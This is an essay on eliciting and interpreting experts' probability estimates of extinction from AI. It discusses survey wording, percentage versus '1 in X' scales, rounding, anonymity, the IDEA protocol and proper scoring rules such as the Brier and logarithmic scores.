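In 2025 Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Things could go that badly without everyone dying. Shendruk defines P(doom) as the probability of extinction, yet she lists a range for Amodei next to Yudkowsky's figure in a table of P(doom) values.

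A person could agree with the title of Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and still think that governments will probably stop anyone from building superintelligence. That person would give a very high probability of everyone dying if someone builds it, but a much lower probability overall. Yudkowsky also rejects the figure of 99.999% that Hinton once attributed to him, which *If Anyone Builds It* calls "an insane degree of confidence".

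*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99% rather than 99.99%. The figures differ by less than one percentage point, but 99% means odds of 99 to 1 and 99.99% means odds of 9,999 to 1. To move from 99% to 99.99%, someone would need evidence about a hundred times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Rounding of this kind makes very high estimates a poor guide to how certain a person is.

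LeCun's "near-zero" estimate comes partly from how other people have interpreted him. Field describes him as believing that the probability is effectively zero, but in the remark Scribner quotes, he said only that catastrophe from AI was "a lot less likely" than nuclear war, and he called any guess a wild one. A reader who gives nuclear war a 10% chance this century might take "a lot less likely" to mean 1%, while one who gives it 0.1% might take it to mean 0.01%.

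### Two honest numbers from one person

In 2026 an author on an online forum published two estimates of the chance of doom, 42.22% and 17.42%. The first came from the author's own reasoning. The author took 11 claims that would each undercut the case for doom, such as that human-level AI isn't coming soon or that AI won't be a physical threat. The author estimated how likely each claim was to fail, and multiplied the results. The second number also took account of superforecasters, whose median estimate in a survey that year was 0.88% by 2050. The author gave them 60% of the weight:

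0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

The 42% this author gave in a debate and the 17% in a policy paper are answers to different questions, and the author published both numbers along with the arithmetic. The gap between them is therefore not in itself evidence of inflation.

The adjusted number depends heavily on the method of adjustment. A year earlier, the same author had given 37.5% on their own reasoning and 3.38% all things considered. Over the next year, the first number rose by less than five percentage points, but the second rose fivefold, mainly because the author changed methods. The author admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages, with the same weights, would have given about 4.9%. The superforecasters had also answered a question about the death of at least 10% of humanity, which is more likely than extinction.

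Hinton drew the same distinction in 2024. He said he personally thought the risk was more than 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. Allowing for the opinions of everybody he knew, he put it at about 10–20%. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the first figure. A reader who finds 50% there and 10–20% in a newspaper could easily conclude that Hinton changes his number to suit his listeners, although he had explained the difference. If he would act on the adjusted figure, a "50%" headline overstates his private belief even though he said it sincerely.

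### What the numbers are good for

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI have no basis in evidence. In a passage that Shendruk quotes, they write that forecasters "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models", so their hunches are no more credible than anyone else's. Shendruk adds that the average of many experts' baseless estimates is also baseless.

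Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no past frequency supports these estimates, but it is harder to accept that expertise counts for nothing. Researchers at AI companies have seen unreleased models and know how well the methods for controlling them work. That knowledge bears on part of the question, but nobody has shown that it makes their probabilities of extinction more accurate. The criticism applies to private beliefs as much as to public statements. If it is correct, a worried expert who believes 5% and says 20% has no basis for either number, but has still misreported the belief.

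Narayanan and Kapoor made their case in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, where a reader, Aryeh Englander, objected to their conclusion that policies to restrict AI would probably increase the risk. He argued that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, nobody can be confident of that conclusion either, and that governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high. Another reader, Malcolm Sharpe, made a point that supports critics of such estimates. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to divert it, but it is hard to say what "doing nothing" about AI would mean, since companies make their AI controllable partly because customers want that.

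Yudkowsky and Soares also dislike single numbers, although they think the danger is extreme. One person may state a high number because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. Sharpe raises this objection against the whole exercise, but they treat it as a reason to ask the third question every time.

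Harford asks what such forecasts are for. Some are small talk, some attract attention or build a reputation, and only some help people make decisions. He retells a story about an astrologer who correctly predicted a death at the court of Louis XI. The king decided to have him executed, but first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. This answer saved his life but gave the king no information about when either of them would die. We can't tell from Harford's list which purpose Hubinger had in mind.

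Defenders of P(doom) reply that even a rough figure separates people who want different policies. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put the probability above 90% and Ball put it below 0.1%. The host of the series found that this difference explained most of their disagreement about policy. He concedes that arguing over whether the figure is 30% or 70% would waste time, but says that more than a third of his guests give figures below 10% or above 90%. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers considers how an estimate would affect his own conduct. He asks whether he could face his young grandson without making a big effort to reduce the risk if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years.

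This is a good defence of asking for numbers, but it depends on people answering honestly. Suppose an official would support strict controls on AI if the risk were above 10%. The two invented experts both believe the risk is 5%, so both should oppose the controls, but they state 20% and 0.1%, and the official will think they disagree about policy. If the official's threshold were 1%, a 5% risk would justify the controls. The worried expert's 20% would lead to the same conclusion, but the dismissive expert's 0.1% would lead to the wrong one.

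### Who gains from high and low numbers

Critics say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from new competitors. Coxon responds to the charge of a financial motive by saying that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. His departure is good evidence that he wasn't trying to raise Anthropic's share price, although he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. It isn't evidence about the motives of Hubinger, who stayed. It also isn't clear that investors will pay more for a company if they are told its product might kill everyone.

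Another answer is that the views came before the money. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that people have been writing about this danger since the mid-2000s. An online defence of Yudkowsky and Soares, *The title is reasonable*, cites their long and consistent record as proof that they literally believe the title of their book. A long record makes a recent financial motive unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a wish to protect one's reputation, because someone who has published the same warning for many years would find it embarrassing to retract.

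Critics also say that safety researchers owe their jobs and standing to a belief that the risk is high. The usual reply is that there are much easier ways to become rich and famous. That reply addresses money better than standing, which depends on what colleagues think. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, put the chance of doom at 70% in 2023 and said that people who put it below about 20% were "being very unreasonable". Someone who works among people with that opinion has a reason not to admit to an estimate of 5%.

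People can also have motives for giving low estimates. Developers profit if customers and governments think AI is safe, and LeCun runs an AI company. Researchers who have spent their careers building these systems may not want to think of their work as dangerous. Critics of AI hype have reputations to protect, and Narayanan and Kapoor would find it awkward to publish a high estimate in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*. Because we can find a motive for almost any estimate, a motive is weak evidence about whether the speaker believes the number.

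People may also withhold their estimates because they fear how listeners will react. In the essay *Varieties of doom*, the writer won't state his P(doom) publicly because he expects an opponent to use it to portray him as a maniac willing to play Russian roulette with everyone's lives. If many people with complicated views do the same, published estimates will come disproportionately from people whose numbers suit their public positions.

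Safety researchers and general forecasters can give different estimates even when everyone is honest, because people's views about the risk affect which group they join. Those who think the risk is negligible have little reason to become safety researchers, so safety researchers will give high estimates on average whatever their incentives. Some forecasters who became worried may also have left to work on safety, which would lower the average among those who remained.

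Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that might resist control. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27, and people in industry 3.57. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

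Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other experts. Unfamiliarity may partly explain this difference, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about how to control it. When Field gave participants short articles about the risks, their opinions hardly changed.

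Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The survey also didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe. But the groups disagreed even though Field collected no personal information, so public performance can't easily explain the whole difference. Years of defending a position might still have shaped what respondents sincerely believe.

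Coxon's resignation post makes the most direct allegation that public and private views differ. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private. If so, their public statements understate what they believe. But Coxon named nobody and gave no public and private estimates to compare, and someone who sounds frightened among colleagues may be talking about a different event or a later date than in their public statements.

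Suppose a viewer hears the worried expert say 20% on television. The viewer can notice that the expert gave no deadline and can find out that the expert works for an organisation that campaigns about AI risk. These facts don't establish that the expert inflated the number, because someone who sincerely believed 20% might also omit the deadline and work there. To detect the gap between the stated 20% and the expert's actual belief of 5%, the viewer would need the expert's answer to the same question when the expert's reputation wasn't at stake.

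## Choosing the wording, the response scale and the audience

Someone who can question an expert directly chooses the wording of the question, the response scale and who will see the answer. Each choice can change the stated probability a great deal, even for people with no reputation to protect. The questioner needs to know how large these ordinary effects are before treating a change as a sign of inflated confidence.

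### Percentages or "1 in X"

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside a tournament for superforecasters and specialists. The graduates, whom Williams describes as mostly from the UK and US, gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The institute then went back to people from the same sample and showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

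| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage, without examples | Median as "1 in X", with examples | How many times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The answer about extinction fell by 13.6 in log-odds, more than three times as far as the dismissive expert's move from 5% to 0.1%. The graduates had no public position on extinction to defend, so inflated confidence is a very unlikely explanation.

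The institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't show which of them lowered the answers. People may treat a percentage as a choice between 1 and 99, but they may also pick a tiny number because they have just read several. Everyone also answered in percentages first, so some may simply have had second thoughts. An experiment could separate the scale from the examples by randomly assigning people to four versions of the question, of which the institute used only two:

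| | Without examples | With examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Original survey | Not used |
| "1 in X" | Not used | Follow-up |

If people who saw the examples still answered about 5% when asked for a percentage, the scale would explain most of the fall, whereas an answer of 0.00001% would mean the examples explained most of it. Researchers could also give everyone both versions and vary which came first. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used a design of this kind with 1,147 people recruited online. Each participant answered two sets of questions at the start of the study and again at the end, with the formats reversed.

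Some evidence suggests that the examples matter. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that was left. They may have had no idea how small the number should be, or they may have wanted to give the lowest probability allowed. In either case, readers should not take their "1 in 30 million" literally.

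Percentages can mislead in the other direction. Karger recalled that a *New York Times* interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. He said she answered that she had to be an optimist and, when asked whether she meant zero, replied, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Someone who heard only the number would have thought she was worried.

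Examples can also help people estimate the chances of rare events. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. Karger said he didn't know whether examples improve forecasts on average, but early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking about rare events produce more accurate answers than others.

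Experts may be less easily swayed than graduates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) suggest that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training might reduce the effect. They add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, so further examples of risks would be unlikely to lower their answers radically. This second argument is weak because those researchers answered in percentages and were never asked for "1 in X". When Karger spoke in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" format on experts or superforecasters. In November 2025, one of its researchers said that its new expert panel included tests of framing, with results to follow.

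Until a questioner has such results, using both scales is safest. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide to presenting risks, recommends giving statistics in several formats. It also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because some readers see that 700 is bigger than 500 and conclude that 1 in 700 is the greater risk. A questioner could therefore read the worried expert's answer back as "20%, or 200,000 in a million", and the dismissive expert's as "0.1%, or 1,000 in a million". An expert who is surprised by the converted figure probably never had a firm number in mind.

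Asking people to imagine a large group of cases doesn't always help. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who were asked to picture a hundred patients with oesophageal cancer and particular characteristics. The disease is so uncommon in the Netherlands that they found this very hard or impossible. An AI expert would find it no easier to picture a hundred civilisations building superintelligence. The medical experts were also uncomfortable with a line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1. When they had to put several answers on the same line, they seemed to space their marks to look neat.

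### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and their results show how much a question's wording can matter when the scale stays the same. They wrote three similar questions about extinction and showed each respondent at most one.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
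| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the median answer for loss of control was twice as high, as it had been in the 2022 survey. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The difference in means, 3.2 percentage points, is about 2.7 standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce.

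Each respondent also had to divide 100% among several kinds of long-run impact, assuming that machines as capable as people will exist. Respondents gave "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. The mean was well below the 16.2% that researchers gave when asked about extinction alone, even though two features of this question should have raised it. The category is broader than extinction, and the assumption rules out the possibility that such machines never arrive. Having to assign probability to good outcomes as well may have made people more careful with the bad ones.

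AI Impacts, which runs the survey, notes in its October 2025 *FAQ* that the median was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the other, and concludes that the finding is robust across questions. That fairly answers the suspicion that one badly worded question produced the result. But all four questions asked for percentages, so their agreement doesn't show that researchers would give similar answers on a "1 in X" scale.

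Wording also affects answers to questions about dates. In an earlier survey in the series, some researchers gave the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen within a certain number of years. The two forms are logically equivalent, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the form affected the answers to every prediction question. The paper averages the two sets of answers to deal with this.

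In late 2025 a dispute arose over how the Forecasting Research Institute had worded a question for its new expert panel. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would later choose each description as the best match. The institute at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected its report in December.

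Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" description assumed a lot of progress, which might have pulled answers upward. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the best match, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Only a second version of the question, with a slower option, would show whether the wording affected the answers.

Newer surveys have asked about different outcomes or questioned different people, so it is hard to read a trend from them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, if AI progress is slow, the median expert sees a 2% chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, three-quarters of respondents put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction above 10%, according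 to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* by the research group Epoch AI. In the 2023 survey, only 38% of researchers put it at 10% or more. The questions were similar, but Epoch AI describes its respondents as "junior AI professionals" with views common in the AI safety community. Katja Grace, lead author of the 2023 survey, said in reply to a forum question in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon.

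Other researchers have avoided relying on a single probability. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about whether AI systems might rapidly improve themselves, and records their reasons. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Neither result can be converted into a probability of catastrophe, since someone might want to stop because of a 5% risk or a 50% one.

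To detect inflated confidence, a questioner should word the question identically for all experts and audiences. If the worried expert answers a question about losing control of AI and the dismissive expert answers one about AI in general, part of the gap between their answers will come from the wording.

### Round numbers

People round their probabilities, so answers pile up at numbers such as 5%, 10% and 50%, a pattern statisticians call heaping. Heaping may partly explain why the median doubled when Grace and colleagues asked about loss of control. If many researchers choose either 5% or 10%, and few choose anything in between, a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The means, which don't jump in this way, differed by only a fifth.

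An answer of 50% may only mean "I don't know", as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999. A questioner who hears 50% can ask whether the respondent means that. Recording the answer as a probability without asking would make someone who doesn't know appear very worried.

Rounding matters more for small probabilities. Rounding 7% to 10% changes the log-odds by about 0.4, while rounding 0.3% to 1% changes them by 1.2, not much less than the worried expert's 1.56. The form should therefore allow answers below 1%, or dismissive people will have to choose between 0% and a number that may be several times higher than they believe.

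An expert who believes 7% could honestly say 10% in public and 5% in private, so that difference alone doesn't show inflation. But rounding can also hide inflation if a worried expert always rounds up or a dismissive one always rounds down, because each choice is easy to defend. A questioner can check for this by asking several questions and seeing whether an expert's rounding always favours the same side.

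### Asking for a range

The IDEA protocol is a procedure for questioning a group of experts. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first answer privately, then compare and discuss their answers, and then answer privately again. The organisers combine the second answers, so nobody has to agree to a joint number. For each quantity, the organisers ask four questions:

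1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The best guess comes third because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it when they choose the ends of the range. The organisers use the fourth answer to compare a cautious expert's range with a bold one's. Suppose an expert expects a criminal group to attempt between 20 and 80 cyberattacks next year, with a best guess of 40, and is 60% confident in the range. To convert this to a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end becomes 40 − 1.5 × 20 = 10, and the upper end becomes 40 + 1.5 × 40 = 100.

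*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. The method requires estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes. Each estimate consists of a most likely value and a range. A computer repeatedly draws random values from the ranges to produce a distribution of total damage. Related work in 2025 used the protocol to translate AI systems' scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests, into estimates of risk.

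Few experts are publicly known for their views on how often one step of a cyberattack succeeds, so most have little reason to inflate that number. But getting accurate answers is still difficult. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists elicitation methods among the field's open questions. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

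The fourth question makes less sense when the expert is estimating the probability of human extinction, because nobody can check a range for that probability against the true answer, as they could with a range for the number of cyberattacks next year. The first three questions are still useful. The worried expert might give 1% as the lowest plausible probability, 25% as the highest and 5% as the best guess. The questioner would then know that the 20% the expert states on television is near the top of the expert's honest range. But an expert determined to defend the public number could also give 20% as the best guess.

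### Belief and plausibility

A range still doesn't show how much evidence an expert has. Lohn proposes that officials keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

He explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides can have one, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance.

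Lohn splits an expert's opinion into the certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), the certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). This split yields the same measures, with belief equal to C, plausibility to C + I and probability to C/(C + N). If the worried expert privately gives C = 0.01, N = 0.19 and I = 0.80, the belief is 1%, the plausibility 81% and the probability 5%.

These answers can be used to check a stated probability. If the expert says 20% but gives the other answers above, the formula produces 5%, and the questioner should ask about the difference. The expert may have inflated the number, or may be handling ignorance differently from the formula. For example, someone who splits their ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would get 0.01 + 0.40, or 41%.

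Lohn also shows that people can disagree less than their probabilities suggest. In his example, a sceptic says 0.1% and a concerned expert says 25%, although both put their belief at 0.05%. The sceptic has much more evidence against a catastrophe, and the concerned expert admits to much more ignorance. An official who knew this would ask the sceptic to explain that evidence instead of asking both to defend their numbers.

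The proposal has a serious weakness where reputation is concerned, because speakers can choose which number to report. Without lying, the worried expert could tell a journalist that catastrophe is 81% plausible, and a dismissive expert with the same private views could say that belief in it is only 1%. Anyone who publishes one of the numbers should therefore publish all of them. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and that these could motivate stronger policies. He also accepts that belief and plausibility are still attempts to quantify what nobody can know, and that experts have less practice estimating them than estimating probabilities.

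### Named and anonymous answers

The most direct way to test whether reputation affects an answer is to change who will see it. A questioner could recruit experts, sort them by their past statements into worried and dismissive camps, and toss a coin for each expert within a camp to decide whether their answer would appear under their name or anonymously. Everything else about the question would be the same. Because chance alone decided who was named, a large difference between named and anonymous answers would have to come from the naming.

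Researchers need to compare the answers within each camp. Suppose naming the experts raises the worried camp's average from 10% to 14% and lowers the dismissive camp's from 6% to 2%. If the camps are equally large, the overall average is 8% either way, and a researcher who looked only at that average would wrongly conclude that reputation made no difference.

A panel of a dozen experts is too small for this test to show that reputation doesn't matter. Answers to the main extinction question in the 2023 survey had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If answers varied that much within each camp, a researcher would need about 37 named and 37 anonymous experts per camp to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point effect, the size of the worried expert's inflation. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 330 of each.

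Surveys of economic forecasters provide some evidence that naming forecasters affects what they predict. Owen Lamont studied forecasters named in *Business Week*'s annual survey and found that their forecasts moved further from the consensus as they gained experience. Tom Stark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia looked for the same pattern in the bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which keeps its forecasters anonymous, and didn't find it. This would be expected if established forecasters exaggerate to stand out when people can see who they are. But the forecasters were not randomly assigned to the two surveys, and the surveys differed in other ways.

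For AI risk, the available comparisons are even weaker. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential risk from AI survey results* thinks the data don't fit a theory which implies that people state lower probabilities in public than in anonymous surveys, because three earlier anonymous surveys produced notably lower estimates than the one under discussion, which was also anonymous. But the surveys had different respondents and somewhat different questions. Their results show that estimates can vary widely even when respondents are anonymous, so comparing one group's public statements with another group's anonymous answers can't isolate the effect of reputation.

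Anonymity prevents the questioner from asking an expert to explain a strange answer, and in a small field colleagues may still guess who said what. As a compromise, experts can give their names to a questioner who promises not to publish them. That removes the public audience, but experts may still want to impress the questioner. A worried expert might answer one way to a researcher from an AI safety group and another way to a researcher from an AI company, so it helps if the questioner belongs to neither.

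### Before and after a talk

When a survey offers only a few wide bands, a modest number of changed answers can move the median a long way. At Nate Soares's talk at Harvard, the median answer to the anonymous survey rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band in about an hour, Kestin and Soares report. The average rose by only about six percentage points, compared with an apparent 20 for the median. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

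The effect depended on how much people already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have changed their answers the most because the arguments were new to them, or because they were more willing to go along with the group. Kestin and Soares could have separated these explanations by sending a recording to a randomly chosen group who watched it alone. Only two of the ten experts changed their answer, which is encouraging for anyone who wants stable answers from experts, but the sample is small.

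Even before the talk, the audience's median was far above the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although Kestin and Soares had adapted their question from that survey. They think the main reasons may include the kind of person who attends such an event and advances in AI since 2023. They had also changed the question by telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded" and by replacing the blank space for an answer with seven bands.

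The bands may have raised the answers more than they appear to. Only one of the seven was below 5%, and the middle one, which a person with no firm opinion might choose, ran from 40% to 60% and was labelled "roughly a coin flip". The bands would also have made inflation harder to detect. If the dismissive expert had privately believed 4% but stated 0.1%, both numbers would have fallen in the lowest band, so the survey would not have shown the difference.

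## Paying for accuracy when the outcome will be known

After settling the wording and the audience, a questioner can still change the reward by paying experts more when their forecasts prove accurate. This works only for resolvable questions, whose answers everyone will know by a set date. Human extinction is a poor candidate, but many narrower questions about AI qualify. Suppose a questioner asks the two invented experts whether AI will cause a power cut affecting more than a million people by the end of next year. Both again believe the probability is 5%, but one would like to say 20% and the other 0.1%.

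### Why honest answers cost least

If the penalty in a payment formula is simply the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, someone who believes 5% does best by stating 0%. Proper scoring rules avoid this. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a rule as *strictly* proper if every answer except the honest one has a larger expected penalty.

The best-known example is the Brier score, also called the quadratic score. Let s be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is (s − y)². A person who privately believes b expects to pay

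b(1 − s)² + (1 − b)s² = (s − b)² + b(1 − b)

The speaker can't change the last term, b(1 − b), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term, (s − b)², is the added penalty for stating s while believing b. It is zero when s equals b and positive otherwise.

Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln s if the event happens and −ln(1 − s) if it doesn't. The expected penalty is −b ln s − (1 − b) ln(1 − s), and its slope as s rises is (s − b) / (s(1 − s)). The slope is negative while s is below b and positive once s is above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest at s = b. The extra cost of stating something else is

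b ln(b/s) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − s))

| | Private belief | Stated probability | Extra cost, Brier | Extra cost, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 5% | 20% | 0.0225 | 0.094 |
| Dismissive expert | 5% | 0.1% | 0.0024 | 0.148 |

Both rules favour honesty, but they differ in which expert they penalise more. The Brier score penalises the worried expert about nine times as much as the dismissive one, because it depends on the distance in percentage points. The logarithmic rule penalises the dismissive expert more, because it heavily penalises people who call something nearly impossible and then see it happen. If the power cut occurs, the logarithmic penalty is 3.0 for someone who said 5% and 6.9 for someone who said 0.1%.

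Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). The choice of rule can affect which of two honest but wrong forecasters ranks higher. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 70%. A forecaster who says 51% has a better expected result than one who says 90% under the Brier score, but a worse one under the spherical score, another proper rule.

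### Rare events

Suppose the questioner pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier penalty. Inflating costs the worried expert $2.25 on average and the dismissive expert 24 cents. An expert who believes 0.1% and says 1% loses less than one cent on average. An official might treat a risk of 1 in 100 very differently from a risk of 1 in 1,000, but the Brier score gives experts almost no financial reason to distinguish between them in their reports.

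The logarithmic rule gives them more reason, but its penalty has no upper limit. Someone who says 0% for an event that then happens owes an infinite amount. Witkowski and colleagues note that an organiser who uses an unbounded rule can't rule out negative payments, which would mean collecting money from the experts. The organiser could refuse answers below 0.1%, but then an expert who believed the probability was lower couldn't report it.

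Luck is a further difficulty, and in a short record of rare events it is more likely to hide understated probabilities than overstated ones. On a single question with a true probability of 5%, the dismissive expert will score better than an honest one 95% of the time. Over 20 independent questions of this kind, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, which gives the dismissive expert the better total under either rule. A worried expert who says 20% every time beats the honest one under the Brier score only if at least three of the 20 events happen, which has a probability of about 8%.

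### When the audience offers a reward too

The derivation assumes that the expert cares only about the score. Listeners can also reward a high or low number, and a simple model shows how the two rewards combine. It is an illustration with invented figures, not an estimate of how any real expert behaves. Suppose a speaker chooses s to maximise

a·s − λ(s − b)²

Here a is the value of the audience's approval for each unit of stated probability, and λ (lambda) is how much the speaker cares about the Brier cost. The best choice is the point at which a slightly higher number would gain as much approval as it costs in accuracy:

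s = b + a/(2λ)

If a is 0.3λ, a worried expert who believes the probability is 5% states 20%. If the chance that anybody will score the forecast falls by half, the expected penalty for inaccuracy does too. λ therefore halves while a stays the same, and the expert states 35%.

The model therefore predicts more inflation at longer horizons if people think distant forecasts are less likely to be scored. This is plausible, because forecasters retire and organisers run out of money. But if audiences also care less about distant forecasts, *a* would fall along with λ, and the inflation might not grow.

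For the dismissive expert, a is negative because the audience rewards lower numbers. A reward of −0.098λ is enough to move this expert's stated probability from 5% to 0.1%. That is about a third of the strength needed to move the worried expert to 20%. If λ then halved while a stayed the same, the formula would give a negative probability, so the expert would say 0%.

Under the logarithmic rule the comparison reverses. The audience's reward would have to be about 52 times as strong to move the dismissive expert to 0.1% as to move the worried expert to 20%. So a questioner who mainly suspects experts of understating a risk should prefer the logarithmic rule. This assumes that approval changes by the same amount with each percentage point, but an audience of sceptics may be much more impressed by a step from 1% to 0.1% than by one from 5% to 4.1%.

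The model also shows why a small payment may fail. Doubling λ lowers the worried expert's answer only from 20% to 12.5%. The questioner would have to multiply λ by fifteen to bring the answer within one percentage point of the expert's private belief. An expert who earns a living from lectures about AI risk won't change their answer much for $10.

### Paying partisans for correct answers

Political scientists have tested whether paying people for accuracy changes answers they give out of party loyalty. In American surveys, supporters of the president's party tend to describe the economy as healthier than its opponents do, even when the question has a factual answer. They may believe what they say, or they may be expressing support for their party.

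In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested this in two national surveys while the Republican George W. Bush was president. The first, in 2004, had 618 respondents, and the second, in 2008, had 1,511. Each asked five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit to discourage people from looking up the answers. Randomly selected respondents earned $1 for each correct answer in the first survey and $2 in the second.

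The researchers counted errors that flattered the respondent's party and subtracted errors that made it look bad. Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were flattering errors and 28.1% were unflattering ones, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. With payment, the bias was 6.1 points, a drop of nearly half. The standard error of that drop was 2.6 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to the removal of most of the bias.

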